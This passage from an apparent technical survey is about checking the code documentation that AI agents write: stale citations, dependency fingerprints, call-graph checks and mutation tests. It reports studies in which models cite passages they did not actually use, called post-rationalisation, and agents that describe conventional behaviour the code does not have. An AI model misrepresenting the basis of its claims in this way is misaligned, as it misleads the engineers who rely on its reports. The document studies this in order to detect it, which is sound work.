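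A program can repeat the search at that commit and compare the results, but the judge must decide whether the search was good enough. For example, if the claim is that only one function writes to a database table called `orders`, a search for `INSERT INTO orders` could miss code that writes to it through a class with a different name, through a function that receives the table's name as an argument, or in a script that someone runs by hand when the database changes.

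A simple safeguard is to check that the search finds the write already known to exist. If it misses that one, its failure to find others is not evidence that there are none.

A search that finds nothing shows that something doesn't exist only if it would have to appear in the place searched. Zheng and colleagues build this distinction into their rules. Their verifier has a complete list of the repository's files, so it reports a conflict if a guide refers to a file that isn't there, unless the build might create it. But if a guide names an automatic testing platform and the repository has no configuration for it, the verifier leaves the claim undecided.

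The claim "nothing else writes to this table" is usually too strong, because code in another repository may write to the same database, and searching this repository can't rule that out. A search can support the narrower claim "no other code in this repository writes to the table" if its patterns cover the ways this project writes to its database.

### Citations that go stale

A citation to a fixed commit always leads to the same text, but the code that people run keeps changing. An earlier study that Zheng and colleagues cite found that most of the more than 3,000 GitHub projects it examined had at some time contained at least one outdated reference to a piece of code. The team therefore also needs to check each citation against the current version.

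Line numbers alone make poor citations because, as Arafat notes, a small reorganisation that moves code by five to ten lines is enough to invalidate them. If the citation also quotes the code, a program can find the quotation at its new position and update the line number, or flag the claim if the quotation has disappeared. Gaigalas runs his quotation check automatically on every proposed change, and the build fails if a quotation no longer matches.

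A claim can also become false while the code it quotes stays the same. Suppose a document says that a job gets three attempts and cites only lines 2–4 of `worker.py`. A developer then changes `MAX_ATTEMPTS` in `config.py` from 3 to 6. The cited lines haven't changed, so the citation passes, but the document is now wrong. Also citing `config.py` would have exposed the change.

Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, propose a check that doesn't depend on the agent citing every relevant file. They give each module (in their system, a directory) a fingerprint that covers its own files and everything it depends on:

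fingerprint(m) = H(contents of m, fingerprints of the modules that m imports)

H is a hash function, which produces a short value that changes if its input changes. A change in any module therefore alters the fingerprint of every module that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Assay stores the fingerprint with each claim and marks the claim as stale when the stored fingerprint no longer matches the current one.

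To see how much rechecking this causes, Tiwari and colleagues attached one claim to every module in five public projects. They simulated edits to four randomly chosen modules and repeated this 100 times. A fingerprint of the whole repository would mark every claim as stale after any edit. The other two options compare as follows:

| Project | Modules | Claims to recheck, using dependencies | Stale claims missed if each fingerprint covers only its own module |
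|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 27.8% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 29.3% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 22.7% |

Ignoring dependencies misses between 23% and 68% of stale claims. A claim counts as stale whenever something it might depend on has changed, and even correcting a spelling mistake in a comment alters a fingerprint. Tracking dependencies misses no stale claims by definition, as long as the program has found all the dependencies. For most languages, the program uses simple text patterns to find import statements, which can miss modules loaded at run time.

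The saving also depends on the project. In FastAPI, most modules are small examples that nothing else uses, so few claims need rechecking. If all three of the job runner's files were in one directory, any edit would mark every claim as stale. Tiwari and colleagues suggest fingerprinting single files as an extension. They also mention documentation as a possible use, but their experiments involve no documents.

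Fingerprints that follow dependencies don't work for claims of absence. If a developer adds a file that writes to the dead-letter store, the fingerprint of `worker.py` stays the same because none of its dependencies have changed. The claim that no other code writes to the store is now false, but only a new search will show it. The program should repeat the searches behind such claims whenever any file in the repository changes.

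## Testing whether a claim depends on the code it cites

An agent can accurately cite code that supports a claim without having based the claim on that code. Suppose an agent assumes, as most programmers would, that a job runner retries failed jobs. It writes that claim, then searches the repository for supporting code and cites the retry loop it finds in `worker.py`. The cited lines exist, appear in the record of what the agent read, and support the claim. But the agent would have written the same claim if the job runner gave up after one attempt.

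### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages of text and a language model uses them to answer a question, often with citations. A citation is *correct* if the cited passage supports the statement. It is *faithful* if the passage was also in the model's context and had a causal effect on the statement.

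Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, and cites a passage containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a passage that agreed, which they call *post-rationalisation*. The output is the same either way, so comparing the claim with the passage cannot show which happened.

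Testing whether a cited passage caused a claim requires changing the input and checking what the model does. Wallat and colleagues argue that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should either change its statement or draw it from another source, such as a different passage or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant text elsewhere and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change either.

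### Planting words in another passage

In one experiment, Command R+, a large model that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers, answered real search questions using five Wikipedia passages per question. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage for that phrase in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

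Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its context.

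When Khan and Bhuyan planted the phrase in a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. They summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but the pooled figure is 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. These rates are far below Wallat and colleagues' 57%, partly because the models differ and partly because Wallat and colleagues counted only runs in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

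Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original lacked. They ask how often the model would have cited the passage with nothing planted in it, and subtract:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | nothing planted)

The control rate must be zero for a passage that the model had not cited, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model's settings make it give the same answer to the same prompt. The experimenters had to measure the control for random passages swapped in from other questions, and the model cited those passages in 17 of 7,625 runs. The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence, because their citation rate after planting looks alarming on its own. If any citation of such a passage counts, planting lowered the rate from 100% to between 79% and 90%. The rate without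 planting was 100% because the experimenters chose passages that the model had cited.

The same paper tests three search agents that other researchers had trained from this Qwen model by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3.0 percentage points worse on the web questions. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement. The result is unsurprising, because an agent with the right answer and the wrong citation earns the full reward. All the models received fixed passages, so the agents might behave differently when they search for themselves.

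A citation that moves to the doctored passage isn't conclusive evidence of post-rationalisation. The passage does contain the words, and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages, so the model could have been following instructions when it cited it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading and did not check the cases by hand. Their test also shows what attracts a citation rather than where the answer came from, so the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times.

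### What drives a citation inside one model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called *activation patching*, and measured whether the model became more inclined to open a citation bracket than to end the sentence.

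Many components contributed to the citation, and a name that occurred in both the document and the question had a large influence. The word "Uganda" in the question is the same in both runs, but replacing the model's internal values at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer itself were not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites may depend on a shallow matching process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

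That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers studied one small model with one short document at a time. To show that the two processes are separate, they would need to trace how the model produces its answers, which they didn't do. They also found a cluster of effects at the end of the answer, just before the citation.

### Changing the fact in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answers depended on the retrieved passages by replacing a date or number in them with a false one and asking the question again. A model that gives the false value must have used the passages, and one that repeats the original value used its memory. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, a Qwen model answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. When the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model gave the true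 date, 1037, but cited two of the altered passages.

Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four models that usually cited their sources attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about the same share as for other claims.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers separated the two kinds of claim no better than chance, and attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That explanation doesn't fit the experiment, because the edited passages contradicted the claims made from memory and the checkers did not detect this. The result mainly shows that those checkers were weak. In ordinary use, though, the passage is unedited and agrees with the claim, so even a perfect support check would find nothing wrong.

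All of these experiments used small or older models and passages of text, mostly from Wikipedia. Extending their findings to code is a reasonable inference, because the same kind of model writes the citations and repositories are full of suggestive names for it to match. But the percentages shouldn't be applied to documentation agents, because these agents choose what to read and usually run on much stronger models.

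### Editing the code and regenerating the document

The method itself carries over easily, because code is simple to edit and a program can confirm what the edit did:

1. Choose a claim and find the lines that make it true or false.
2. In a private copy of the repository, change those lines so that the behaviour the claim describes is different. Run the code to confirm that it is.
3. Make everything else in the copy agree with the new behaviour, including comments, tests and existing documentation.
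4. Give the copy to the same agent in a fresh session, with the same instructions and tools.
5. Compare what the two documents state about that behaviour.

In the retry example, a tester can replace `5 * (attempt + 1)` in `retry.py` with `5 * 2 ** attempt`, which changes the waits from 5, 10 and 15 seconds to 5, 10 and 20. An agent that follows the code should write that the wait grows by five seconds each time in the original and doubles in the edited copy. If it writes "exponential" both times, the claim did not depend on the formula, even though it happens to be true of the copy.

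The other possible explanation for that result is that the agent read the original formula and mistook linear growth for exponential. A further edit, to `return 5`, can test this because the wait then never grows. If the agent still writes "exponential", it is clearly not getting the word from that line.

Before the comparison, somebody has to decide which claims should change. The claim that the waits between attempts are 5 and 10 seconds is true of both versions, so it should stay the same. The attempts also happen at the same times under both formulas, so the confirmation in step 2 should call `backoff(2)`, which returns 15 for one and 20 for the other.

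Running the code is a better way to check whether an edit matters than asking a model. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) examines cases in C and Java where models wrongly classified whether an edited program behaves like the original. In 37 of them, the model got a detail of the language wrong, mainly how C's `++` and `--` operators change a variable.

It is easy to leave the original value where the model can still read it. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true date in a heading, and they wrongly counted its answer as memory. This roughly doubled the measured rates. In a repository, the old value may remain in a test, a README file or the version history, where an agent with a shell can find it. The test copy of the repository should therefore have a fresh history, and the agent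 should have no web access. To test whether the agent trusts comments over code, the tester can leave an old docstring in place, but should score that test separately.

Edits should also be plausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved a date by two to five years, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory for 4.6% of claims, compared with 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases at the standard distance of 18 to 40 years, a larger Qwen model gave the edited date but added that it looked wrong. A documentation agent might similarly write that the code doubles the wait but that this looks like a bug. That counts as following the code, since the agent reported the new behaviour.

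### Sensitivity and stability

A single edit tests one claim. Over several edits, two rates summarise how closely the text follows the code:

sensitivity rate = claims that changed to fit the new behaviour / claims about behaviour that changed

stability rate = claims that kept their meaning / claims checked after a change of layout only

The stability rate is needed because text can also change at random. If an agent writes "linear" or "exponential" with equal probability, whatever the code does, a quarter of its document pairs would have "linear" before the edit and "exponential" after it by chance. This looks like sensitivity, but the agent's stability rate for that claim would be only 50%.

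In the following invented results, an agent documented each edited copy of the job runner five times. The edits in the first four rows change behaviour.

| Edit | Claim before | True after the edit | Claims that did what they should |
|---|---|---|---|
| `MAX_ATTEMPTS` from 3 to 4 | Three attempts | Four attempts | 5 of 5 |
| `5 * (attempt + 1)` to `5 * 2 ** attempt` | Exponential waits | Exponential waits | 0 of 5 |
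| `except TransientError` to `except Exception` | Other errors go to the caller | Any ordinary error leads to another attempt | 4 of 5 |
| Last line of `run` deleted | The job goes into the dead-letter store | The job is dropped | 3 of 5 |
| Blank lines and line breaks only | All four claims | The same four | 19 of 20 |

The sensitivity rate is 12/20 = 0.60 and the stability rate is 19/20 = 0.95. A grader who read only the new documents would give the claim about waits full marks, because it is true of the edited code. Comparing the new document with the earlier one shows that the claim did not change. The average hides this too, so the results for each claim are worth reporting.

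### What mutation studies have found

Programmers have long made small deliberate changes to code, called *mutations*, to check whether their tests detect faults. Researchers have also applied the idea to descriptions of code, though less often than one might expect. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari et al., 2025) found that the vast majority of the studies it reviewed used edits that preserve behaviour, and recommended more work on edits that change it.

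*An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics* (Nguyen, Vu et al., 2024) tested models with both edits that preserve a program's behaviour and edits that change it. One example is the Java method `belowZero`, which returns true if an account balance ever drops below zero. Removing the balance check makes the method return true after the first operation, whatever the balance is. The small model phi-2 still described the edited method as returning true if the sum of the operations is below zero. In the main experiments, four models of the time, including GPT-3.5, were better at keeping their output the same when behaviour stayed the same than at changing it when behaviour changed.

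Each model's score is the average similarity of its outputs before and after an edit. Like word overlap, this is a coarse measure for documentation, where changing one word can reverse a claim.

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) had people compare a model's summaries of a program before and after a change. They gave the model the program with the prompt "Explain the following code snippet in plain English", mutated the program, and asked again in a fresh session. They counted a mutation as detected if a person could identify the change from the two summaries. Some mutations altered a constant or an operator such as `<`, and others removed, repeated or moved a statement.

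Their first experiment used 324 mutations of 12 Python programs that GPT-4 had largely written, with GPT-4 also writing the summaries:

| Type of program | Mutations detected |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes with parallel threads | 17.3% |

Neither the kind of mutation nor its position in the program made a statistically significant difference. Two people classified the summaries independently and agreed on 96.6% of them.

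Some summaries were too general to mention the changed detail, so they fitted both versions. Others described the original behaviour although the code now did something else. When Khatib and colleagues removed a line that advances an index in merge sort, GPT-4 still wrote that the program advances it. In another program, they changed a function to print the contents of customers' shopping carts but left the label "Wallet: " in place, and GPT-4 wrote that the function prints wallet balances.

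A documentation check should count these failures differently. A page that describes the old behaviour is wrong, while one that never mentions the index may be incomplete but makes no false claim about it. The detection rates combine the two, so they aren't error rates.

On 150 mutations of 50 short human-written programs, GPT-4's summaries revealed 49.3% and those of the newer GPT-5.2 revealed 85.3%. GPT-5.2 did best on changed constants (92%) and worst on changed statements (76%). In more than 48% of the cases it detected, it also called the code wrong, with words like "bug" or "will crash". Khatib and colleagues suggest that it may partly be recognising departures from familiar algorithms. If so, it might do less well on ordinary business code, which has no textbook version.

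One person classified these 300 results, so the exact figures are less certain than the large difference between the models. The study includes no edits that leave behaviour unchanged, so it has no stability rate. Most of the 50 programs are single functions that fit easily into a prompt, and GPT-5.2 was not tested on the larger programs where GPT-4 did worst. An agent documenting a repository has to find the changed line before it can describe it, and it may write the page from another agent's summary of that line. So 85.3% is probably optimistic for whole repositories, even with models stronger than GPT-5.2.

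### Repetitions and cost

Khatib and colleagues set the model to give its most likely output and ran each version once. A single run is less reliable with an agent, because one different search early on can lead it to different files. Both the edited and unedited repositories therefore need repeated runs, and those on the unedited repository show how much the text varies when the code stays the same.

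A few runs are enough to detect a clear effect. Suppose the agent writes "linear" in all five documents about the original code and "exponential" in all five about the edited copy. If the edit had no effect, the chance that five of each would be split this way is 1 in 252. The chance is 1 in 20 with three runs of each version, and 1 in 2 with one. Three runs of each are therefore the minimum, and five are fairly convincing.

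Estimating how reliably the agent follows the code takes more runs. If a claim changes correctly in five runs out of five, the true rate could still be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level. Ten out of ten raises that lower limit to 74%, and twenty out of twenty raises it to 86%.

Each repetition is a complete documentation run, so costs grow quickly. With five runs for each of the four behavioural edits in the table, the layout edit and the original, the total is 30. Putting all four behavioural edits into one copy reduces this to 15, but it works only if no edit affects another edit's claim, and an agent is more likely to notice something odd about a copy with many changes. For a large repository, a team can regenerate only the page being tested and any summaries it is based on. It makes sense to test mostly claims that would do damage if they were wrong, such as what happens to a failed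 payment, plus a few chosen at random.

There is not yet a good substitute for regenerating the answer that takes much less compute. Abbas and colleagues tried to spot claims from memory by comparing the probabilities a model gives to a value with and without the passages, which takes roughly a hundredth of the compute. The score was informative, averaging 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But claims from memory were rare, and even among the most suspicious claims, at most 45% of the flags were right. The method also needs probabilities that the makers of closed models don't provide.

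### When a correct claim is enough

One objection is that readers need correct claims and don't care how the agent arrived at them. If a job does go into the dead-letter store, a sentence saying so is just as useful whether the agent read the last line of `run` or guessed.

An edit test adds nothing for a claim that somebody has thoroughly checked against the code, but few teams check every claim. They check some and trust the rest, which is reasonable only if the agent's claims depend on the code. An agent that guesses is right where the code is conventional, so a sample of claims about conventional code can look excellent even when the claims about unusual behaviour are wrong. Its pages will also be wrong after a developer changes the code and the agent rewrites them from the same assumptions.

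The objection is stronger for questions about the world than for documentation of a single commit. It is reasonable for a model to reject evidence of a 1967 iPhone, and Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence. But the code at a commit determines what the program does at that commit, so an agent that describes the usual behaviour when the code does something else is wrong.

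Passing the test doesn't prove that the original claim came from the code. Abbas and colleagues found that one Qwen model could give the right value for 220 of the claims they tested without seeing any passages, but it still switched to the false value for 191 of these when they edited the passages. It may have relied on memory until the passages contradicted it. A documentation agent could likewise write a conventional claim from memory and drop it only when the code contradicts it. That is good enough for most purposes, because the agent would probably have written something else if the code had been different.

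The test also measures how an agent tends to work, while the document under review came from a single run. An agent that follows the formula in nine runs out of ten may have written this document in the tenth, so the most important claims still need to be checked directly against the code.

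## Checking described call paths

Much of an architecture document consists of statements such as "`run` calls `dispatch`, which calls `send_email`, which writes to the mail log". Engineers use these call chains to decide where to look for a fault and what else a change will affect. One wrong link can lead them to the wrong file, even if the rest of the page is accurate.

The evidence for a chain of calls is spread across several files, because the line that calls a function is often far from the code that shows what the function does. *Context-as-AI-Service* (Gawde, Repantis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method documented as removing an object and freeing its resources. Nothing in the method's own file contradicts this, but the method passes the removal to a separate layer, which postpones it until the next processing cycle.

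A reader can follow such a chain by hand if each step has its own line citation. To check many chains automatically, a team needs a *call graph*, which has a point for each function and an arrow, or *edge*, from each function to every function it calls. A call graph is stricter than CodeWiki's dependency graph, whose edges can also represent imports or inheritance.

### Building the graph from the text

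*PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool of the same name that builds call graphs for Python by *static analysis*, which examines a program's text without running it. The tool first records what each name in the program might stand for, going over the code repeatedly until the record stops changing. Then, for every call, it draws an edge from the function that contains the call to each function that the called name might stand for.

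In one example from the PyCG paper, a method called `apply` takes a message and a function, and calls the function on the message. The program uses `apply` once with `encrypt` and once with `decrypt`. PyCG records that the parameter may hold either function, so it draws edges from `apply` to both. Pyan, an older tool, misses both edges because it doesn't follow functions passed as arguments.

Two figures describe the accuracy of a tool like this:

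precision = correct edges in the tool's graph / all edges in the tool's graph

recall = correct edges in the tool's graph / all edges in the true graph

In a 2021 test on five Python packages, PyCG averaged 99.2% precision and 69.9% recall, with recall ranging from 61.6% to 89.7%. Salis made the reference call graphs by reading the code, which took about ten hours per package, so all five packages are small (under 3,500 lines). A comparison with the output of three tools revealed 90 edges, out of 2,506, that this reading had missed.

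PyCG misses calls for several reasons. It ignores `getattr`, which lets a program look up a function by a name it computes while running (a form of *reflection*). It doesn't track built-in types, so it can't resolve a call such as `list.append()`. And without a library's source code, it can't find the calls the library makes, including calls to *callbacks*, which are functions that a program passes to a library for the library to call later.

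PyCG also counts some calls that can't happen, because it ignores conditions and loops and assumes that either branch of an `if` statement may run. This did little harm on the five small packages, but *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023), which introduces a competing tool, reports that PyCG's precision fell to 0.19 in one of the paper's tests. The competing tool takes the order of statements into account, but its precision was still only 0.35.

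Recall can also be lower than the first evaluation suggests. *DyPyBench* (2024) compares PyCG's graphs with calls recorded while 39 Python projects ran their tests. PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of the recorded edges. Android tools have a similar problem. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024), static tools that use a deliberately inclusive method still found only 21% to 67% of the methods that ran. *CPyGraph* (2026) reports that a newer Python tool does no better than PyCG on the 112 tiny programs that Salis and colleagues wrote to test single language features. Both tools find every call in 103 of the programs and report no false calls in 111.

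An edge missing from a static call graph is weak evidence against a document's claim that the call exists. Because the graph has a recall of 49%, a check that rejected every edge missing from it would reject about half of the true edges.

### Recording the calls in a run

*Dynamic tracing* runs the program and records each call as it happens. Python has a built-in function for this, `sys.settrace`. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) used it to record the order of calls and each function's arguments and return value. A trace includes calls made through tables, reflection and callbacks, because the program has already selected which function to call when the trace records it.

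A trace covers only the code that ran. If no test makes a payment fail, the trace won't contain the code for failed payments. A trace can also miss calls that did run. Li and colleagues excluded libraries with large parts in C, which a Python tracer can't follow. They also recorded only three levels of calls below each test, since unlimited traces were 6.2 times as large, so a call at the fourth level would be missing.

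Getting an unfamiliar project to run may take more work than tracing it. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool based on GPT-4 to set up 100 Python repositories in isolated environments. Only 15 passed all their tests and produced usable traces. A team documenting its own software should find this much easier, because it presumably already runs its tests.

The two kinds of graph are most useful together. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) compares them edge by edge to find faults in static tools, looking for "boundary edges", which appear only in the dynamic graph although their caller appears in both. Someone checking a document can use these edges to identify functions where the static graph is known to be incomplete.

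### The check, edge by edge

1. Split the description into edges, each with one caller and one called function. Note any stated order, such as "then" or "before". Treat "writes to the store" as an edge too, because a write is usually a call.
2. Find both functions at the documented commit. Record their files as well as their names, since several functions may share a name.
3. Build the static graph, and list the calls whose target the tool couldn't work out.
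4. Run the program under a tracer, with inputs that should take the described path.
5. Look up each edge in both graphs and label it.

An edge is *confirmed* if the trace contains it, or if the static graph contains it and the call can refer only to that function. It is *contradicted* if neither the trace nor the static graph contains it and the tool has found the target of every call in the caller. Otherwise it is *undecided*. A stated order of calls is contradicted if the order in the trace is different. If a document says that `run` calls `send_email`, but in the graphs it does so through `dispatch`, the statement is imprecise and the reviewer should ask for the missing step.

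Suppose that `dispatch` in the retry example finds the function for each job in a table:

```python
# dispatch.py
HANDLERS = {"email": send_email, "invoice": issue_invoice}

def dispatch(job):
    return HANDLERS[job.kind](job)
```

PyCG can often follow a lookup with a fixed key, such as `HANDLERS["email"]`. Here the key comes from the job, so it isn't known until the program runs.

An agent writes, "For each job, `run` calls `backoff`, which sleeps, and then `dispatch`, which passes email jobs to `send_email` and invoice jobs to `issue_invoice`. When the attempts run out, `run` puts the job in the dead-letter store." The reviewer traces one email job for which `send_email` raises a `TransientError` every time. To avoid waiting 30 seconds, the test replaces `sleep` with a Python function that returns at once. This also makes the call visible in the trace, since Python's own `sleep` is written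 in C. The trace shows `dispatch`, `send_email`, `backoff` and `sleep` in that order, three times, and then the call that stores the job.

| Asserted step | Static graph | Trace | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run` calls `backoff` | Present | Present | Confirmed |
| `backoff` calls `sleep` | Absent; `backoff` calls nothing | Absent | Contradicted |
| `run` calls `dispatch` | Present | Present | Confirmed |
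| `backoff` comes before `dispatch` | No order recorded | `dispatch` comes first | Contradicted |
| `dispatch` calls `send_email` | Target unknown | Present | Confirmed |
| `dispatch` calls `issue_invoice` | Target unknown | Absent | Undecided |
| `run` calls `dead_letter.put` | Target unknown | Present | Confirmed |

The name `backoff` makes it easy to assume that the function sleeps. The check can show that this claim is false because the function's only line makes no calls. The edge to `issue_invoice` is undecided only because the test job was an email, and tracing an invoice job would settle it. Reading the table would also settle it here, but may not in larger systems, where other modules often add entries when the program starts.

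A more inclusive static tool would draw edges from `dispatch` to both functions in the table. Those edges would correctly show which calls are possible, but they wouldn't mean that `dispatch` makes both calls for any one job.

The trace should also be checked against the description, because a description can omit steps. The trace contains five edges that start in `run` or `dispatch`, and the agent's text mentions four of them, omitting the edge from `run` to `sleep`. The text asserts six edges, not counting claims about order, and four of them appear in the trace. Its precision is therefore 4/6 = 0.67, and its recall on this path is 4/5 = 0.80. A document needn't mention every helper function, so someone has to decide which omitted edges matter.

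### When the call happens

A correct edge doesn't show when the call happens. The edge from `run` to `dead_letter.put` would be the same if `run` stored the job after every failure, after the last failure, or after every success. All four claims in the agent's original sentence about three retries, exponential backoff and a raised error are wrong, but none contradicts an edge in the graph.

In compiler theory, a line has a *control dependency* on a condition that governs whether it runs. A single call may have several. *CoRe* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of code analysis, describes a short loop in C that copies part of a message into memory only if the input satisfies conditions on five different lines. A call graph would show one edge for that copy and none of the five conditions.

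Comparing traces of different inputs gives some evidence about when a call happens. For the job runner, the reviewer could trace three email jobs: one that succeeds at once, one that hits a `TransientError` every time, and one with malformed data that raises some other error. Only the second trace contains the call to `dead_letter.put`, so the claim "failed jobs go into the dead-letter store" is too broad. Three traces can't prove that the call never happens in other circumstances, so somebody still has to read the conditions in the code or test the outcomes systematically, as the next section describes.

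### How well models follow calls across files

Li and colleagues' benchmark, RepoReason, measures whether agents can work out what code does across a whole repository. It uses tests from seven Python projects ranging from 1,200 to 775,000 lines. A typical test ends with a statement such as `assert len(cache) == 5`, and the agent has to supply the number. To keep agents from recalling the answer, the researchers had a language model change the test's inputs and variable names, then ran the changed test to get the new correct value. The agents could read files but not run anything.

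| Model | All 2,492 tasks | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.98% | 80.27% | 47.39% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1-Terminus | 60.96% | 74.03% | 41.71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.86% | 75.92% | 30.85% |
| Kimi-K2 | 54.74% | 69.38% | 35.66% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50.56% | 61.35% | 35.50% |

These models are from 2025, and current ones probably do better, but the errors are still informative for documentation. In one task, an agent had to list paths of at most two steps through a network. It understood the network and traced the paths, but included paths of three and four steps. A document with the same error would describe the calls correctly but leave out a condition.

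Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the number of separate inputs that determine a result. With more than 20 inputs, accuracy fell below 40% for most of the models, though not for Claude. Neither the amount of relevant code nor the number of steps the program took predicted failure once they had allowed for the number of inputs. But the remaining correlation between the number of inputs and success is only −0.127, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in success. The number of inputs would therefore be of little use for guessing which paragraph of a document is wrong.

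DeepSeek scored 73.15% on the original tests and 60.96% on the changed ones, which suggests that memory had helped. Li and colleagues also report that it passed the original and failed the changed version in 10.71% of cases. That figure can't refer to the same set of tasks, because a drop of 12.19 points means that at least 12.19% of tasks went from pass to fail. The changed tests may also be harder, so it is uncertain exactly how much memory contributed.

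RepoReasoner, despite its name, is a separate benchmark, and one of its tasks is closer to describing a call path. A model receives a test and a pool of source files and must name the files the test uses when it runs. Its answer is checked against a trace. The results below are for pools in which about half the files were relevant.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.836 | 0.372 |
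| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.821 | 0.373 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.814 | 0.318 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.674 | 0.475 |

Most of the files these models named were right, but the models left out more than half of the files that ran. No model gave the exact sequence in more than 18.6% of cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models noticed direct imports but failed to follow longer chains.

The recall figures may be too low, however. Wang and colleagues say in one place that the pool contained all the relevant files and in another that it contained a subset. If files were missing, no model could have reached full recall. With only relevant files in the pool, DeepSeek-R1's recall was still just 0.357, although listing every file would have scored 1.0 if the pool was complete. The models are also older and had no search tools. As far as the result carries over to documentation, it is a reason to look for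 omitted steps as well as invented ones.

Models show a similar difference between recognising a connection and finding all of them in smaller programs. *CoRe* has 12,553 tasks based on 180 programs of 21 to 100 lines in C, C++, Java and Python, and each task stays within a single function. When Xie and colleagues asked ten models whether one variable or line depends on another, those trained to reason step by step scored at least 80% on a measure that combines precision and recall. When the models had to list everything that a line or variable depends on, most of these reasoning models scored below 40%. The models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, are also from 2025.

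A clear summary of a function is little evidence that the model could correctly state what the function calls. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) finds that models did well at summarising, translating and writing code but generally did poorly at producing call graphs. Training them on static analysis improved their performance on the simpler analysis tasks but did not improve their coding.

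### Finding the chains that agents overlook

Gawde and colleagues at Meta tried to improve the documentation by helping the agent find relevant code. Their system, Context-as-AI-Service, keeps a searchable index of source code, tests, examples, reference pages and documentation for outside software the project uses. An agent can search it by exact words or by meaning, for instance with the query "deferred removal semantics". The search returns short passages with their locations, and the agent can then open the files.

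They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two tasks in a company codebase of about 200 source files. In both, the agent could already read files, search for words and jump to definitions. The first task was to improve the comments in a file of roughly 900 lines. Without the index, the agent wrote comments for five undocumented methods and flagged no existing comment as wrong. With the index, it made the same five additions and found problems in four existing comments. One was the comment about immediate removal. According to another, two objects are equal if their IDs match, but the code also compares a second object behind each one.

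The second task was to check a tutorial that a chain of models had written. The ordinary pipeline confirmed 17 claims about the code and passed the tutorial. A review with the index then found four more problems. For example, the tutorial built an interactive object from a mesh, but the software creates touch support only for simple shapes. Pointing at the object would have worked, but touching it might have failed without an error message. Each statement in the tutorial could pass a check against its own file, because the problem lay in how the components connect.

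The eight additional findings are examples of what agents overlook, but they don't measure how often agents overlook things. One is only a suggestion for a shorter way to write a line of code. Gawde and colleagues kept a finding only if the ordinary workflow had missed something, so the comparison couldn't have favoured that workflow. They don't report how many false alarms they discarded, and outsiders can't inspect the codebase.

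More searching may also explain part of the gain. On the first task, the agent averaged 2.4 model calls without the index and 17.6 with it, although it finished faster with the index, in 3.2 minutes instead of 4.1. An agent with ordinary tools and an instruction to trace every dependency might have found some of the same problems. Gawde and colleagues list that comparison as future work.

### Giving the agent the graph or withholding it

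A team that has built a call graph can give it to the agent before the agent writes, or keep it for checking the text afterwards. Giving it to the agent should improve the text. Arafat found that adding a graph of imports to the search system made citations across files 24 percentage points more complete. An import shows only that one file may use another, so a call graph ought to help more with call paths. But Arafat's figures are unreliable, as the section on citations explains, and the models were small.

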